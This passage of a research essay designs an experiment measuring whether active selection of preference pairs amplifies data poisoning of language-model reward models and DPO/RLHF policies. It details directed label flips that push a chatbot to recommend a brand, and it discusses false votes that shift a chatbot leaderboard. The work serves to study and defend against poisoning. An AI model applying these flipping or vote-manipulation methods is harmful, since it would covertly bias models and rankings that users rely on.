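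These studies do not give an amplification factor. Min and colleagues simulate uniform sampling but not the active rule. Khosravi and Huo's certificates remain valid under any sampling rule, because they require only that the site fix the pair before the vote. For the same reason, they cannot show which rule gives an attacker more influence. Khosravi and Huo also note that the operators never published the rule used when the votes were collected, and that the public data contain no arm with randomly drawn pairs. All the corrupted votes in these studies are simulated, so the number of real ones is unknown.

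The outcome is also only a ranking. The public file lists the two models, the winner, the time and a scrambled voter identifier, but no prompts or answers, so no one can train a reward model or a policy on it. A false vote that raises a chatbot by five places may change which model people choose without changing how any model behaves.

The most useful data the operators could release is the probability that the site would draw each pair at the time of each vote. Their weighting method needs these probabilities, so they may already have them. Researchers could then reweight the votes to approximate uniform sampling and see how a given set of false votes affects the ranking with and without reweighting. The approximation would be poor for pairs that the site almost never drew.

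The site could do better by drawing 5% of its battles uniformly at random and marking them in the data. At the public file's average rate of roughly 3,700 votes a day, this would give about 67,000 random votes a year. With 129 models, that is only eight votes per pair but about 1,000 per model, which is enough for a rough set of scores.

The operators could also release the votes they rejected as suspicious and the reason for each rejection. Researchers could then check whether false votes cluster on the pairs that the active rule favours. Detection misses some attacks, so the counts would be too low, and the undercount might differ between close and lopsided pairs. Planting known false votes in a private copy of the data would give an exact count. Where users have consented, the operators could publish prompts and answers with the drawing probabilities, which would let researchers extend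 the comparison to reward models.

Some of this information could help attackers, so delaying its release by several months would make sense. Keeping the sampling rule secret seems to protect the site very little, since the omnipresent strategy worked without knowledge of the rule.

Researchers could already simulate part of the comparison by generating honest votes from the published scores, drawing pairs with the 2024 rule in one arm and uniformly in the other, and adding the same attacker to both. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) provides most of what this simulation needs. It compares uniform sampling with a rule designed to find the best model and tests the Arena's 2024 rule as one of four sampling policies, but it includes no attacker. Its rule for finding the best model would be worth testing against one. Nine times out of ten, that rule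 draws a pair that includes a model not yet confirmed or ruled out as the best. False votes for such a model could keep its position undecided, so the site would keep showing it and give the attacker more chances to vote.

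## A controlled experiment for language-model pipelines

Simulated votes can show how many false labels a selection rule lets in, but measuring what those labels do to a model requires a training experiment. Such an experiment could measure amplification directly by combining two existing methods, Melikidze and colleagues' selection pipeline and Wu and colleagues' label flips.

### Selection rules, flips and doses

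The experiment would vary how the learner picks pairs, how the attacker changes labels, and how many labels the attacker may change. The pool, the starting model, the label budget and the training settings would stay the same.

A workable scale is a pool of 40,000 pairs and a budget of 4,000 labels, bought in ten rounds of 400. All arms would share the same random first round, because an active learner can't score pairs sensibly without some labels. After that, an ensemble of five reward models would supply the scores, and each model would continue training on the enlarged dataset after every round. The five selection rules would be:

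- Random: draw pairs uniformly from the pool.
- Entropy: take the pairs whose average predicted probability is closest to 50%.
- Ensemble disagreement: take the pairs on which the five models split most evenly.
- Gradient-based: take the pairs whose gradients least resemble those of pairs already labelled, as ActiveDPO does.
- Half random: pick 200 pairs per round by disagreement and 200 at random, to test whether a cheap precaution removes some of the amplification.

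The attacker wants a chatbot to recommend a certain brand. In 6,000 of the 40,000 pairs, exactly one response mentions the brand, and honest judges don't care about the mention. A simulated judge would draw one honest label for every pair before the experiment starts, so two arms that select the same pair get the same honest label.

The experiment would compare three conditions: no corruption, random flips and directed flips. Random flips are equally likely to hit any label in the round. Directed flips reverse only labels on which the brand's response lost. The attacker would be the strong adversary described earlier, who sees the honest label before deciding whether to flip it. As in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the learner would get only one label per query, so it could not undo a flip by repeating the query.

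With 4,000 labels, doses of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% come to 20, 40, 80 and 200 flips. Spreading them evenly over the rounds keeps the attacker from using them all at once in one arm and slowly in another. At the highest dose, the attacker may flip 20 labels per round. The random arm would include about 60 brand pairs per round, and the brand would lose about 30 of those, which is usually enough for the 20 flips. Unused flips carry over to the next round.

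At a dose of zero, the type of flip makes no difference, so each selection rule needs one clean cell and eight poisoned ones. The five rules need 45 cells in total.

These doses may be too low for random flips, which halved the reward margins in *Aligning to Illusions* only at rates of 16% or more. A 20% random-flip dose would be worth adding.

### Four controls

An active learner may request more brand pairs than a random one, or too few for the attacker to use the full allowance of flips. To match exposure, the experimenter counts the flips in each round of an active run and gives a random run the same number in the same round. This is stricter than Uy's version, which matched only the average share of wrong labels at the end. If the random run has too few brand pairs to flip, the experimenter can lower the active run's allowance instead.

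Exposure probably won't fully explain an attack's success. Zhi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between the share of planted images selected and the attack's success, so exposure accounted for about half of the variation in success (0.70² = 0.49).

In the *forced inclusion* control, the experimenter puts all the flips into training, whatever the selector would have chosen, and picks the other pairs at random. This estimates the ceiling on the attack's effect. If forced inclusion produces only three points of excess harm, a null result in the main experiment means the attack was weak. One active arm slightly exceeded Zhi and colleagues' version of this ceiling, so running the control twice, once with the flips in the first round and once with them spread over all ten, would give a more believable estimate.

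*Retraining from scratch.* When training continues from round to round, a label from the first round is used in ten rounds of training and one from the last round in only one. This difference may matter a lot. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested models after different numbers of passes through the data in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, an earlier version of the DPO study discussed above. With 1% chosen flips, the gap in reward between triggered and ordinary answers grew from 1.32 after two passes to 2.95 after five.

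To separate the effect of the set's composition from the effect of learning order, the experimenter shuffles the final 4,000 labels from the active arm and trains a new model on them from the starting weights. If the harm stays the same, it comes from the set's composition. The control should also use new random seeds. *Towards Comparable Active Learning* (2023) cites two studies in which sets chosen by one model were less useful for training another, even when the models differed only in their starting weights. A poisoned set might also harm the model that selected it more than others.

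The *flip transfer* control moves the active arm's corrupted pairs, with their false labels, into the random arm's dataset, replacing the same number of randomly drawn pairs. It tests whether the active learner's flips are more harmful on their own or only when combined with the other pairs the learner chose. To complete the comparison, the control also moves the random arm's flips into the active set.

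Each of the four resulting datasets needs a clean twin, which is the same dataset with the honest labels restored. Suppose that the excess harm, measured against these twins, is as follows:

| | Other pairs chosen by the active learner | Other pairs drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| Flips from the active arm | 23 points | 20 points |
| Flips from the random arm | 15 points | 13 points |

In the invented example from earlier, the full active arm had 26 points of excess harm and the random arm had 13. The gap of 13 points has three parts, two of which are in the table. Moving the active learner's flips into the random set raises the harm from 13 to 20, so seven points come from which pairs the attacker got to flip. Another three come from the surrounding pairs (20 to 23). The last three (23 to 26) come from the effect of false labels on later queries, which is absent in the random arm because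 its queries don't depend on the labels. These three points are missing from the table because restoring labels in a finished dataset cannot change which pairs the learner requested.

The order of the steps slightly affects the split. Starting with the surrounding pairs would attribute two points to them and eight to the flips. A large difference between the two orders would mean that the flips and the surrounding pairs interact.

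### What to record after each round

| Measurement | How to take it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted labels acquired | Count flips, and also the brand pairs on which a flip was possible | Differences in exposure, and attackers who ran out of opportunities |
| Reward margin on target pairs | Average gap between the brand's response and its rival on 500 held-out pairs, divided by the spread of gaps on ordinary pairs | Damage to the reward model before the policy changes |
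| Clean held-out accuracy | Share of 2,000 ordinary pairs ranked correctly | General degradation |
| Policy attack success | Share of 500 new prompts on which the policy recommends the brand | The harm a user would meet |
| General quality | Win rate with an independent judge, scores on standard benchmarks, and response length | Side effects, and runs that have collapsed |

Pairwise accuracy cannot replace the margin as a measurement, because in *Aligning to Illusions* it was less sensitive than the margin to the share of swapped labels. The correlation between reward and response length is also worth recording. In the same experiment, it rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half of the labels were swapped, so a model trained on pure noise still ranked responses, partly by length.

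A drop in answer length is also an early warning. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the Gemma-2B model that ended up writing nothing was already producing answers less than half their original length by step 100 of 625.

Training a policy after every round would take a lot of compute. A reasonable compromise is to measure the reward model after each of the ten rounds and train policies only after rounds two, five and ten.

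### Two training routes from the same labels

The experimenter would use each finished dataset twice, once for DPO and once to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Since both methods use identical labels, any difference in harm comes from the training method. The reinforcement learning prompts should be the same in every arm, because Rando and Tramèr's backdoor depended on both the reward model and how often the policy was trained on poisoned prompts.

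Theory and experiment appear to disagree about whether DPO or RLHF is easier to poison. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* proves that, for policies that are log-linear in fixed features, the number of poisoned pairs an attacker must add for DPO is at least a certain multiple of the number for RLHF. This multiple grows as the attacker's target moves away from the reference model, so an attacker who wants large changes should find DPO relatively harder to poison. Pathmanathan and colleagues concluded that DPO was easier to poison, though their comparison did not isolate the training method. Neither result shows how a selection rule would change the comparison.

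The penalty strength β also has to be the same in every arm. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a lower β made the attack more effective, because it let the model move further from where it started. A developer who tuned β separately for each selection rule could create or hide amplification without changing the labels.

### How many runs each cell needs

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can end with quite different attack success rates. Suppose that the standard deviation between runs is 8 points, and that the experimenter wants to detect the gap of 13 points in the invented example. The usual formula for comparing two averages is

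n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × 8² / 13² ≈ 6 runs per arm.

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Excess harm subtracts a clean baseline in each arm, so the comparison involves four averages instead of two. Their errors add, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4 and the answer is about 12 runs per cell. The formula also assumes that the standard deviation is known. Estimating it from the same runs raises the two answers to about 7 and 13.

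Under each selection rule, every poisoned cell is compared with the same clean cell, so an extra clean run improves every comparison. With 18 clean runs and nine runs in each poisoned cell, each comparison is as precise as with 12 runs in every cell (1/18 + 1/9 = 1/12 + 1/12), and each selection rule needs 90 runs instead of 108.

The 8 points are an assumption, and the number of runs needed depends heavily on it. In Oh and colleagues' harmlessness experiments, the win rate varied between seeds by 1 to 5 points with the better judges. With Beaver as the judge, Gemma-2B's win rate varied by 20 points under both selection rules, which would require about 75 runs per cell. Attack success may vary more or less than win rates do. A pilot would help, but three runs would be too few, because the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

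Testing each model on more prompts is a poor substitute for more runs. With 500 prompts and a success rate of 30%, sampling error is about 2 points. If the total standard deviation is 8 points, doubling the number of prompts would only reduce it to 7.9.

Pairing active and random runs by seed can help, because some of their variation cancels in the subtraction if they share the pool, the first round and the starting weights. A single global seed does not ensure this, since the two selectors make different random draws. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (2024) explains that one additional draw anywhere in the program can change the model's starting weights, the data split or the order of the training batches. The benchmark therefore uses separate random number generators for the selection method, the data and the model. A poisoning experiment needs a fourth generator for the attacker.

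### Intervals for a ratio

The amplification factor is a ratio of two noisy differences, so it needs a wide interval. A bootstrap estimates the interval by reusing the observed runs:

1. From each of the four cells (active and random, poisoned and clean), draw as many runs as the cell contains, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the two excess harms from these draws and divide one by the other.
3. Repeat 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the ratios.

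If the runs are paired by seed, the experimenter should draw whole seeds, so that the four runs belonging to a seed stay together.

With 12 runs per cell, a standard deviation of 8 and excess harms of 26 and 13 points, the amplification factor is 2.0, with an interval of about 1.2 to 4.1. Such an experiment could show that amplification exists but would give only a rough estimate of its size. Even with 48 runs per cell, the interval would be about 1.5 to 2.7.

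The ratio is least reliable when the random arm's excess harm is small. If the true excess were 3 points, almost a fifth of the bootstrap draws would have a negative denominator. The experimenter could decide beforehand to calculate the ratio only where the interval for the random arm's excess harm lies above zero, and to report the difference in points in every case.

### Many comparisons and a plan fixed in advance

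Comparing four active rules with random selection in eight poisoned conditions gives 32 tests for a single outcome. If selection made no difference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level would be about 80%. Uy used Holm's method, which keeps this chance to at most 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

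With protection on this scale, the experimenter would need about 25 runs per cell instead of 12 to have an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point gap at the strictest threshold. If the main question is narrowed to whether disagreement sampling amplifies 2% directed flips, tested once for DPO and once for reinforcement learning, there are only two tests and about 15 runs per cell are enough. The other cells would still map the dose curves, but as exploration.

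The experimenter has to choose the main question before seeing results, because choosing it afterwards brings back the multiple-comparisons problem of the 32 tests without disclosing it. The experimenter also has to make less obvious decisions in advance, such as whether to drop runs in which the model collapsed and when to stop adding seeds. Uy kept the plan in the project's own repository and acknowledges that registering it with an outside body would be stronger.

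### Where the experiment could mislead

A simulated judge makes the experiment affordable but may answer more consistently than people do. Honest labels for nearly tied responses should be close to random, so a judge that always prefers the higher-scoring response would make the honest data unrealistically good at outweighing the attacker's labels. People also sometimes decline to choose. On a hard robot task in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, teachers that skipped some comparisons or called them equal were more useful than one that always gave a perfect label. If people skip close pairs, an active learner that seeks them out gets fewer labels than it requested, and the attacker's share of the labels rises. Repeating the main comparison with a few thousand human labels would show whether the simulated judge had distorted the result.

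Tuning only one arm can distort a comparison. In *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023) used a small search to choose the learning rate, weight decay and data augmentation before active learning began. On standard image datasets, their random baseline then exceeded the originally reported results of several recent active methods. In one case, a well-configured model trained on 200 labels reached about the same accuracy (44%) as an earlier study's model trained on 1,000. In a poisoning experiment, every arm should get the same small search on clean data before any labels are flipped, and then keep its settings. Tuning during the attack could undo some of the damage, because the validation labels are clean.

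The attack needs the same care, with equal effort spent on adapting it to each arm.

*Saturation.* A quick forced-inclusion run at each dose before the main experiment would show where the ceiling lies and which doses are worth testing.

A comparison based on one seed, or very few, can show a difference that doesn't exist. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compares two reinforcement-learning algorithms on a simulated robot, with five runs each. A standard test gave a p-value of 0.031 and the bootstrap interval for the difference excluded zero, even though the two algorithms performed the same.

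Averages can mislead even with many seeds. Lee and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which ignores the best and worst quarters of the runs. That is sensible for comparing robots, but it would miss an attack that succeeds completely in one run out of five, which a plot of every run would show.

The round size and the size of the first random batch can also change the result. In Lüth and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 image classes, information-gain selection did worse than random selection until they made the rounds smaller, and then it matched random selection. They also found that active selection helped most on datasets with rare classes. Brand pairs resemble a rare class, so the result may depend on how rare the experimenter makes them. Repeating the experiment on a second pool that was not used to choose the settings would test whether the finding carries over.

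### What it would cost

Oh and colleagues timed one cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy on an H200 data-centre GPU. It took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. A run has either 156 or 625 cycles, depending on how they counted training steps, so an active run would take 8 to 31 GPU-hours and a random run 0.4 to 1.6.

Running each of the five rules 90 times would take about 2,900 to 11,400 GPU-hours. That is two weeks to two months on eight GPUs, and it would cost roughly $9,000 to $34,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. These figures exclude reinforcement learning, the four controls, evaluation and any human labels. On the other hand, scoring a fixed pool probably takes less compute than Oh and colleagues' procedure, which generates new responses in every cycle.

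A reduced version would compare disagreement and random selection, each with clean labels and with one dose of directed flips, for a total of four cells. With 12 runs per cell, it would take about 200 to 800 GPU-hours.

### Reporting checklist

A reader can check an amplification factor only if the paper gives:

- the size and make-up of the pool, the number of target pairs in it, the label budget, the round size and the size of the first random batch
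- the exact formula of each acquisition function, and whether the model continues training or restarts after each round
- what the attacker sees, wants and may change, and whether the experimenter adapted the attack to each arm
- the settings search that each arm received, including β and the number of passes through the data
- for each run and round, the selected pairs, their honest labels and the flips
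- attack success in every cell, clean baselines included, before any subtraction or division
- the difference in excess harm with its interval, for the reward model and for each policy, and the ratio only where the rule fixed in advance allows it
- the result of every run, including collapsed ones, with the number of seeds
- the registered plan and every departure from it
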